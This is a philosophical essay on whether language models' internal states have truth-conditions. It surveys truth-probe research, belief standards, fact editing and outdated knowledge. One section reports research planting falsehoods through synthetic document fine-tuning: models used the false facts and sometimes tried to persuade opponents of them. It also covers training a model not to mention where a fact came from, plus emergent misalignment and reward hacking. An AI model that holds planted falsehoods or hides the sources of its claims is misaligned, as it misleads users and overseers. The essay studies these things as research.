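An untrained model cannot work out who received the mango. If it counts as implementing an algorithm for this once φ is applied, φ must be doing most of the computation. Goldstein and Levinstein raised the same worry about powerful probes for the Othello board, but here it applies to interventions, which were supposed to resolve it.

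### Which maps should count?

The simplest answer is to allow only linear maps. Nanda and colleagues changed discs in Othello-GPT by adding a fixed direction to the activations, so the theorem does not apply to their result. The restriction also fits how networks work, because each layer begins with weighted sums and can easily use information in linear form. However, networks are not linear throughout, and researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. Linear maps can also compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. In the largest model, the maps' scores rose during training along with the model's performance. This inclines Sutter and colleagues towards the linear view, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally.

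Another answer is to require that a map keep working on new inputs. The test with new names separated the trained model from the untrained one, as it should. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends a version of this answer. If a child passes the matching test with shapes and faces because she compares the two results, she should also pass when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. Likewise, a map that fits how the system works should predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined.

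According to the paper, a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, however contrived, but generalisation determines which of these facts explain anything, and good explanations also suit the interests of the people who want them. People choose which new inputs to care about, but they don't determine whether a map fitted to one set of names works on another, so the role of interests need not make content observer-relative again.

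Generalisation also helps us decide what counts as an error. Suppose a network treats one pair of different pictures as matching. If we describe it as implementing the simple circuit imperfectly, it has misrepresented that pair. But a more complicated circuit, with an exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and under that description it has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. To count the answer as a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the simpler circuit, such as its success with new inputs, or training that corrected the network whenever it treated different pictures as the same.

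Training suggests a third answer, to settle content first and computation second. Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have all argued, in different ways, that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. On this view, the gate attached to the doors has states about the doors, and these limit how we may describe its computation. Content would then not be observer-relative just because programs are, since it would not come from the program.

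This seems the best answer for the historical accounts of content. A map that researchers construct after training had no part in shaping the network. The patterns that φ groups together may have nothing else in common, so no correlation between that group and the world explains why training kept the network's weights. An untrained network has no training history, so on these accounts its states would have no content even if φ fitted perfectly. But the answer is only as good as the account of content behind it, and training history did not settle whether the X-ray classifier's state was about the disease or the label.

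### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan separates content from computation in a different way. She holds that a computational theory of vision describes physical states and the mathematical function they compute, such as one that picks out sharp changes in the light falling on the retina. The claim that these states represent the edges of objects is, for her, a gloss that connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, which is how people see objects. In a world where such changes in light usually came from shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but "shadow" would be the more useful gloss.

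On this view, a full account of how Othello-GPT gets from moves to predictions need not mention discs. We talk about a disc on E6 because we want to know why the predictions are legal. The intervention makes the state false under that gloss, and there is no further fact about whether it is false. The gloss depends on what we are trying to explain, but it is not arbitrary, since a gloss about chess pieces would explain nothing.

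If Egan is right, a network's states do not have the observer-independent truth-conditions at issue in the third of the five questions. A defender of teleosemantics would reply that some of the explanations she calls glosses concern the system's own history. Flies kept frogs alive because they were food, whether or not any biologist was interested. The mathematical description is also probably no more objective than the gloss. The gate's voltages left open whether it computes AND or OR, but its connection to the doors, given the job it was installed to do, determined what a high output indicates.

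### The mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind revives the argument about the wall in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that symbolic computation is a description that depends on a "mapmaker", an agent that already has experiences and divides continuous physical processes into a finite alphabet of meaningful states. Until the mapmaker does this, there are no symbols to compute with. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, retell his example of a single changing voltage that could be read as Beethoven's Fifth, the same music backwards and upside down, or a series of stock prices.

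Lerchner argues that manipulating symbols could never produce experience, though he allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of what it is physically made of. His argument doesn't directly show whether a machine's states can be false. For that, we would have to add the premise that only an experiencing agent can give a state its truth-condition, which the historical accounts deny. A network could also have false states about an Othello board without experiencing anything, so finding such states would not refute Lerchner.

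Ma and Kanai reply that he confuses interpreting a system with describing what it implements. They agree that labelling a voltage "1" is a convention, as is the threshold between high and low. But once engineers have fixed the threshold, the transistor determines whether a given voltage opens the next gate. Many descriptions fit a single sequence of voltages, but most of them don't match how a working circuit would respond to voltages that never occur. Ma and Kanai therefore require that any computational property relevant to consciousness stay the same when the system's variables are relabelled and be reflected in how the system responds to interventions.

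This answers the voltage example, but the theorem makes the appeal to interventions less secure, because contrived maps also pass intervention tests. Ma and Kanai do say that the choice of variables must be constrained by the system's actual behaviour and by successful predictions, which is close to requiring generalisation. Their two requirements would still not be enough to fix content. The reflected Othello board raised the same difficulty, and only the state's connection with the moves resolved it. Ma and Kanai do not object to causal connections of that kind, but they leave open whether these, or a history of selection, help to determine what a system computes.

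If the mapmaker is a physical process in the brain that sorts continuous signals into categories, we need a reason why a machine could not contain a similar process. Lerchner answers that the mapmaker must already have experiences, but that is a claim about minds, and the voltage example doesn't support it.

### Would brains have content?

A brain contains at least as many moving molecules as a wall, so if a free choice of mapping makes the wall run WordStar, it makes the brain run WordStar too. Putnam used his construction to argue against the theory that human mental states are computational states, which he had once defended. Neuroscientists also have to choose which mappings to allow. They usually relate brain recordings to their models by linear regression, but some think linear maps allow too much and others think they allow too little.

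Searle accepts that a brain, too, is a computer only relative to an observer. This is consistent with his view that human thoughts get their content from the biological powers of the brain and not from any program. But then the argument about the wall shows at most that programs don't fix content in either brains or machines. To show that machines differ from brains, Searle needs a separate argument that nothing in a machine, including its training and its causal connections with the world, can do what biology does in us. The Chinese room doesn't provide one, because the man in it has only the program to work with.

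If all content, including our own, depends on an interpreter, then an interpreter's thought that the rock's state A means "it is raining" needs another interpreter to give the thought its content, and so on without end. Egan's view avoids this regress if the people who supply the glosses have thoughts whose content is not itself a gloss. Something other than interpretation then gives those thoughts their truth-conditions, and we can ask whether a trained network has it too.

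## Probes that separate true from false sentences in a language model

Language models take in sentences, which already have truth-conditions because speakers of the language gave them meanings. In the last few years, researchers have looked inside these models for a state that differs between true and false sentences. Such a state would seem to be good evidence that a machine takes some things to be true.

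### Building a truth probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually read the vector at the last token, which the whole sentence can affect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows a typical procedure.

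1. Collect sentences whose truth-value is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Their basic set has 1,594 sentences, half of them true.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the last token's vector, h, at one layer. In the Llama model that they study most closely, h has 4,096 entries.
3. Subtract the average of all these vectors from each one, and fit the formula σ(w·h) to the truth-values of 1,116 of the sentences.
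4. Test the formula on the other 478.

Researchers call w the truth direction. They usually use the AUC to measure how well it ranks true sentences above false ones, as with the X-ray classifiers. A simpler way to get a truth direction, without fitting, is to subtract the average vector for false sentences from the average vector for true ones.

A full stop can change what a probe measures. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study of small models by an independent researcher, uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and a probe can respond to the word itself. Before the first layer had computed anything, the AUC was 0.534 on average without the full stop and exactly 0.5, which is chance level, with it.

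### Why the early probes failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023, in "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried a method that didn't require sentences labeled true or false. It searched for a feature of the activations that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later reported that a linear probe was enough to separate true from false sentences, and that changing the activations along the probe's direction affected the model's answers.

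Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data contained no negated sentences, so they added some. They report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Burns's method was also unreliable when they rephrased sentences using negation.

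Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe trained on sentences without "not" also works on negated sentences depends on the layer. In their main model, which has 32 layers, such probes were almost perfect on new sentences without "not" from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the probes' AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

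The following table suggests what the early layers were tracking.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Would it be true without "not"? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

The two columns agree for sentences without "not", so training on those sentences alone cannot determine which column a probe learns. In the early layers, the probe evidently learned the right-hand column, which depends only on whether the city and country match.

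Lennart Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that models have a separate direction for each column. Let t_A be the vector from the average false sentence to the average true one among sentences without "not", and let t_N be the corresponding vector among negated sentences. Define

t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2.

Then t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P, so

t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

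This product is the average change in the score of a probe pointing along t_A when a negated sentence goes from false to true. If t_P is longer than t_G, the product is negative, and the probe scores false negated sentences higher on average than true ones. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger's group had studied in that model, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P.

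The reversal persists into later layers in some models. Vicidomini tested a model with 1.5 billion weights at layer 14 of 28. A direction fitted to sentences without "not" had an AUC of 0.981 on such sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G had an AUC of 0.954. The angle between t_A and t_N was about 115 degrees. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, which may be why this small model still had the reversal halfway through its layers.

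### Counting, arithmetic and obscure facts

The probes do less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. A probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The longer sentences may differ in other ways, and the study did not check whether the models could answer such questions correctly when asked. If they couldn't, we would expect their activations to hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

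Vicidomini concludes that a model's truth signal is concentrated in one direction for facts the model can state correctly and spread over several for facts it cannot. He compared a full linear probe with a single axis, the main direction along which the members of each true–false pair differ. For 45 pairs of common facts, the axis had an AUC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. For 250 pairs from a collection with many obscure facts, the axis had 0.792 and the probe 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32 per cent of 200 sentences from that collection.

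The gap between the two methods is weak evidence for this, because a full linear probe also multiplies the activations by one list of weights and so uses a single direction too, though a better chosen one. Vicidomini's figures for 14 models do not support his further claim that, within each family of models, the gap shrinks as the share of facts the model can complete grows. The two Llama models fit the pattern, but the larger Granite model completed more facts than the smaller one (34 per cent against 26) and had a slightly larger gap. Of the two Gemma models, the one that completed fewer facts had a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). The results do suggest that true and false sentences are easier to separate when they concern familiar facts, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

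A probe with two possible answers also has to classify every sentence as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes with a third answer, "neither", and tested 16 models. They found a signal for "neither" distinct from the signals for true and false, so a low score on an ordinary truth probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the sentence as false.

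### Truth, common opinion or fit with the text

To train a truth probe, researchers need sentences that everyone agrees are true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that the true ones are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe trained on them could be responding to truth or to any of these other properties. It could also be responding to how well a sentence fits the preceding text, since that information would help a network predict text. Researchers can investigate which it is by testing the probe on sentences that have some of these properties but not others.

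| Test | If it tracks truth | If it tracks common opinion | If it tracks fit with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular misconception, with no text before it | low | high | no clear prediction |
| A long-abandoned theory, after a request to speak as a Victorian | low | low | high |
| A plain fact, after a request to answer everything wrongly | high | high | low |

TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted directions that separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, school science questions and biology exam questions. In two of three small models, these directions were nearly perpendicular, and the school science direction did not work on TruthfulQA. This counts against reading the science direction as a general representation of truth. It doesn't show that the direction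 tracks common opinion, which would require it to score the misconceptions consistently higher than the right answers. A direction fitted to 50 examples from TruthfulQA itself identified the right answer 72 to 81 per cent of the time, but it may reflect how the right answers are worded, such as a more cautious style.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested a probe on abandoned theories. For each of 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those discussed so far, play the characters. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones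 averaged 1.

One method was to train the model on 300 questions answered in character. The model then almost always identified itself as the character, but the probe's scores for false statements that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Prompting the model to play the character also changed the scores little, which counts against the idea that the probe tracks how well a statement fits the text.

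A score of 0.43 is high for a falsehood, but that probably has more to do with the topics or the wording than with any response by the probe to what people have said in the past. False statements on the same topics that nobody in the character's position would have believed had similar scores. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart also pointed in a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

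Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report contrary results in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They put yes-or-no questions to Gemma 3 27B, supplied each answer in turn as if the model had given it, and read the activations at the word "yes" or "no". When the conversation began with an announcement of "opposite day" and a few examples of wrong answers, wrong answers to the questions moved to the factual side of the probe's direction and right answers moved to the other side.

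Perhaps the direction had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction that also used examples from opposite day, so that it would separate right from wrong answers in both settings. They then replayed a role-play in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new direction still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions, but it classified answers to questions about chakras the wrong way round. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8 per cent to 0, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

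Fit with the text does not fully explain the activations either. After the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its activations for questions about such a civilisation hardly changed, even though "yes" would fit the story. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the activations reversed as the model switched roles. The direction seems closest to tracking what the speaker the model is playing would sincerely assert.

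Neither study explains why one found large changes and the other small ones. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's part of the conversation, but report that putting them in the model's part made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the studies used different models. Another is that the model in the chakra conversation had apparently already made the strange claims, whereas the training for the characters consisted of general questions and answers.

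*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why truth would be hard to separate from fit with the text. True sentences tend to appear near each other, as do false ones, so a model can predict a text better by tracking how reliable it has been. In line with this, a linear classifier separated true from false sentences in Llama 3 8B with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and last layers, and false sentences earlier in a text affected the model's predictions. If this is right, a model needs some sensitivity to truth to work out what fits, because it can only detect that a text is unreliable by recognising some of its errors.

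A passage can also change the truth direction without any role-play. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one, then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the passage. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and moved closer together in the middle layers, but never coincided. The passages in one collection contradicted what the models had learned in training. In the last layer of the Llama model, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. Passages that agreed with what the model had learned did not have this effect.

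We can't tell from the angle whether the model came to treat a different response as true. People also change their minds when they read something that contradicts what they thought, so a model could be sensitive to a passage and still track truth. The chakra conversation is more troubling because it contained no evidence about chakras, only someone talking as if chakras had powers.

### Four standards for a belief

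Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a language model's internal state is enough like a belief to be worth calling one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language from its speakers would start by assuming that they are right about whether it is raining, but not that they are right about monetary policy. The probes meet this standard almost perfectly for simple facts about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is harder to test and does less to explain why models succeed. Requiring accuracy makes sense as a way to find beliefs but not as a definition of belief, because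 a model trained entirely on faulty atlases might have many beliefs about cities, nearly all of them false. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves treat true beliefs as the place to start, before looking for false ones.

A state meets the standard of *coherence* if it represents a sentence and its negation as opposites, represents paraphrases alike and also works for combinations of sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that the probe trained on simple sentences also worked on negations and on sentences joined by "and" in the middle layers of their Llama model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports further support from models each fine-tuned on one of four rival accounts of the world. In all 12 models where the test was possible, negating claims from the account a model had learned lowered their scores, and negating claims from the other three raised theirs. The evidence on coherence is fairly good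 for capable models, but coherence alone does not show which of the rival readings is correct. Being true in the Sherlock Holmes stories is also a coherent property, since a sentence and its negation are not normally both true in them.

The probes do worst on *uniformity*, which requires the same representation of truth across different subjects. The directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in two models, and probes for short lists failed on longer ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities, the truth directions they found were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. But adding such questions also helped a probe trained on one-step sums to work on facts about cities, raising its average AUC from 0.96 to 1. *Social Priors* also reports that a direction fitted once to one model, using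 sentences about cities and Spanish translations, had a median AUC of 0.96 in 15 models. But with a cut-off that accepted only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically recognised just half of the true ones.

A model that fails this standard may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because researchers could hardly use a representation that they had to find again for every subject. They accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense. We would still say that people have beliefs about arithmetic if their brains handled arithmetic and geography differently.

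The last standard, *use*, is the closest of the four to the belief role because it requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false and changed the activations along the truth direction to see whether its answers got worse. Adarsh and colleagues report that pushing the activations along their truth vectors reliably changed the models' answers. These tests show that the state affects how a model labels or responds to a statement, but a belief about Paris should also affect what someone says about trains, visas and the weather there.

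Sturgeon and colleagues come closer to testing this. They made the model assert a false statement in character, then either challenged the model or asked it a question whose answer depended on the statement. After training on 300 examples, the Llama model defended false statements 14 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 35 per cent, while it defended true ones 65 per cent. It defended false statements with higher probe scores more often, from about 7 per cent at one standard deviation below the average score to about 27 per cent at one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, and does not show that the internal state caused the model to defend the statement.

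The probe scores also do not always match the model's behaviour. A more thorough form of character training made the same model defend false beliefs of the period 62 per cent of the time and reason from them 70 per cent of the time, though their probe scores rose by only 0.12. Another version was trained on harmful medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). It defended false claims slightly less often, 56 per cent of the time, but the scores of claims denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The probe evidently misses some of what leads a model to stick to a claim.

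Lampinen and colleagues found that the same change to the activations could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. So there is some evidence that the model uses these states, but not that one state plays the same role wherever a belief would be relevant. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also be stable over time. People's beliefs usually last until they learn something new, but in the argument about consciousness, the activations switched sides with every turn.

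### Classifying a sentence as true and being true

Herrmann and Levinstein describe the state they are looking for as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false. A state can sort sentences in this way without being true itself.

Suppose someone who reads Hungarian takes a pile of cards with Hungarian sentences on them and punches a hole in each card whose sentence is true. A machine that sorts the cards by whether they have a hole then classifies the sentences correctly. It can do this without representing anything, so it need not have any true states. A person who reads no Hungarian can sort the cards too, and if she trusts whoever punched them, she may also know that the sentence on a punched card is true. If that sentence says that Toronto is in Canada, she has a true belief about the sentence but does not gain a belief about Toronto from it.

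Her belief and the belief that Toronto is in Canada have different truth-conditions. If Hungarian speakers had used their word for Canada as a name for Mexico, the sentence on the card would have been false, but Toronto would still have been in Canada. A state that tags a sentence as true might be like the tray, like the woman's belief about the card, or like an ordinary belief about Toronto, and a probe could have the same AUC in all three cases.

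A system can also have true states without classifying any sentences. A dog may correctly believe that its bowl is full without having views about which sentences are true. Othello-GPT's state for the square E6 can be true or false of the game, even though the model's inputs are moves rather than sentences. So a model that lacked a truth direction could still have true states.

At layer 7, an early layer of the Llama model, the probe classifies "Paris is not in Australia" as false. If the activations there represent that Paris and Australia do not belong together, then the state is true despite the probe's classification, and the mistake is in the researchers' interpretation of the probe's direction, not in the model.

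Knowing that Toronto is in Canada requires a state that is true if and only if Toronto is in Canada, while knowing only that a certain sentence is true requires a state that is true if and only if that sentence is true. Sorting true sentences from false ones correctly is not enough for either kind of knowledge. Someone who understands the sentence "Toronto is in Canada" can easily move from taking it to be true to believing that Toronto is in Canada, because the sentence is true if and only if Toronto is in Canada. A model that can make this inference should be able to use the fact in tasks that do not involve judging the sentence.

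Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of how researchers could test this. A user about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether it now recommends the newspaper. If it did, and if similar changes worked for many other sentences, the state would be doing more than sorting true sentences from false ones. The test would not settle whether the state is about umbrellas or about what people write about them.

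## A planted falsehood and an out-of-date fact

Changing a model's activations affects only one answer. To make the model keep giving a wrong answer, researchers have to change its weights. A stored answer can also become wrong after training because the world changes.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME that overwrites one fact at a time. The best-known example makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME treats part of one layer as a lookup table, in which a matrix of weights, W, multiplies a vector k that the model has computed for the subject, "Eiffel Tower". The result, Wk, passes information about the tower to later layers. The researchers find a vector v that would make the model answer "Rome", and replace W with

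W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. They choose u so that the change affects other subjects as little as possible.

The new association runs in one direction. If researchers change the landmark a model names for Seattle, its answer when asked about the Space Needle stays the same, and changing that takes a second edit. A person can answer both questions from a single belief. Even so, a fact like the Eiffel Tower's location is widely connected inside a model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a model's internal features for the Paris and Rome versions of this fact and found that features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared while features for French history disappeared.

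### Planting a fact with documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) plants a falsehood in a model by ordinary training. Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the falsehood for granted, and train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with direct editing of the weights and with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) written to be as convincing as possible. They planted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others were blatant errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each falsehood, they used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages in the SDF training.

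One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. To see how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety advice for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Across the 24 facts, both SDF and prompting usually made the model use the planted fact in such tasks, though less reliably when the fact was blatantly false. Direct editing usually failed.

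The prompted models often gave up the planted fact when a second model argued against it for four turns, or when the researchers told them to ignore false training and reason from first principles. Most SDF models kept to it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one transcript, the model mentions that 350°F is the common advice but still settles on 450°F. The model trained on the false law of gravity was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The state had the role of a belief in one task but not in the other, so there may be no simple answer to whether the model believed the law.

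Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same for the prompted models, which often abandoned the claims under pressure, so passing such a probe is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date. Even when a probe detects a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect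 that the probe relied on this.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact, and tested it on new ones. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The trained model was easier to talk out of a fact than an SDF model trained on that fact alone.

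Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words, and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" were common when the original model processed a false fact but rare in the trained model. A further round of training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised some of the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may only have taught the model not to mention the source. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that beliefs planted with SDF failed to stop training on reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) from causing wider misbehaviour.

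The state planted by the baking documents is false if it represents that cakes bake at 450°F, but true if it represents only that the documents give that temperature. The X-ray classifier raised the same problem about the disease and the label. The tests favour the reading about cakes, because the model uses the state to program an oven, and 450°F is the wrong setting whatever the documents contain. They do not prove it, any more than the umbrella test would. But this doubt applies equally to everything a model learns from text, so it is no reason to treat the planted state differently.

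### A governor leaves office

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked a version of Llama 2 who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, and it answered "Wolf". Tom Wolf was governor when the model's training data ended in September 2022, but Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023. The answer is false, but it is less clear whether the internal state that produced it is also false.

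The state might represent that Wolf is governor now. If so, it became false in January 2023, although no weight had changed. It might instead represent that Wolf was governor in September 2022. In that case it is still true, the mistake is assuming that nothing had changed by 2024, and the model could still know something about 2022. Or the state might only link Wolf with the office, and have no definite truth-condition until a question supplies a date.

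Models can use dates to choose between stored answers. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. When they copied the activations at the end of the subject's name from one year's prompt into the other's, the answer for the copied year became more likely and the other year's answer less likely, while the probabilities of the subject's remaining answers hardly changed. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of the effect was specific to the subject. The researchers included only subjects for which the model gave correct answers for at least two years, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models date facts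 correctly.

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. Each model could produce the newer name for some of these changes when the question included a date. For 4 to 10 per cent of those changes, it preferred the older name without a date and the newer name with one. In these cases, the model gave the newer name 61 to 81 per cent of the time when a date came before the question. That rate is partly a result of how the researchers chose the cases.

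If a state is about the present, we also need to know which time counts as the present. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They asked models for the current year, and they looked for the year at which a model stops continuing "In [year] there" with "was" and starts using "is" or "will". In chat models, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data. They then gave a small model a different current year in its prompt. The year it stated matched the new one in 94.6 per cent of 351 tests, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7 per cent. A model can state that the year is 2058 and still write about 2040 in the future tense.

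This inconsistency doesn't rule out a state about the present. In Washington Irving's story, Rip Van Winkle sleeps for twenty years, through the American Revolution, and wakes up thinking he is still a subject of the king. He is wrong about the date too, but his belief is about the day he wakes, because that is when he acts on it. Similarly, if a model uses its state about Wolf to answer questions about who is governor today, we have a reason to count the state as being about today. If the model retrieves the state only for questions about 2022, we have no such reason.

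Training a model to keep track of when a fact holds is harder than training it to store the fact. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, stored facts in small sets of extra weights and supplied the current time with each question. They asked 62 pairs of questions, one dated before a fact changed and one dated after. With either of two such methods, the model answered none of the pairs correctly. The same model got 59 pairs right when its prompt included the full dated history, and all 62 when a search supplied four dated records. Separate experiments showed that the extra weights could store facts.

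The dated reading therefore fits some of what models store, but not everything.

### Two models alike inside

Imagine two worlds that are the same until the morning of Shapiro's inauguration. In one, he takes the oath at noon. In the other, a snowstorm delays the ceremony and Wolf remains governor until the evening. At one o'clock, a user in each world asks the same model who the governor is.

1. The models have the same weights and receive the same input, so their activations are the same.
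2. Each has a state that represents Wolf as governor at that time.
3. The state is true in the world with the snowstorm and false in the other.
4. Nobody can know what is false, so the model in the world without the storm does not know that Wolf is governor.
5. If the other model meets the remaining conditions for knowledge, it does know.

So two models can be alike inside and differ in what they know. Someone who examined only their weights and activations could not tell which of them had knowledge, because the evidence would be the same for both. The fifth step is conditional, and someone who thinks no machine can know anything will not accept that its condition is ever met. But the first four steps already show that, in this case, no one can tell a true state from a false one by inspecting the inside of the models.

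Dating a state prevents later events from making it false, but its truth still depends on more than the model's weights. Suppose two models with identical weights each have a state that represents Wolf as governor in September 2022. One learned this from honest reports, and the other from word-for-word identical reports that someone had forged in a world where Wolf had already resigned. Only the first model's state is true. SDF is a practical version of this, since researchers could train a model on the same documents about cakes whether or not cakes bake at 450°F.

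A result from Elbadry and colleagues might look like a counterexample. They trained probes to distinguish facts that had changed since a model's training from facts that had not. On questions about the years after training, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.95 across six models. They also compared pairs of models on identical questions about posts that had changed hands after one model's training data ended but before the other's did. In 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons, the probe for the model with the older data gave the higher score. The probes evidently respond to what each model has learned and not just to the wording of the question.

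But a change that happens after training cannot affect the weights, so a probe can only detect signs that a change was likely. In September 2022, anyone could read that Wolf's last permitted term would end in January. A governor's sudden death would leave no such sign. The researchers took their labels from a copy of Wikidata made on 27 April 2026. If a club had dismissed its coach the next day, a newer copy would have given a different label for the same activations. Such a probe can predict changes well and still give the same score whether or not the snowstorm happens. The model also may not use the signal. When the researchers removed the corresponding direction from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 outputs changed.

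Inspecting a model's internal states can still rule out knowledge, for example by showing that the model has no state about the governor, or has one but never uses it. To confirm knowledge, we also have to check who the governor is.

### Truths that the inside settles

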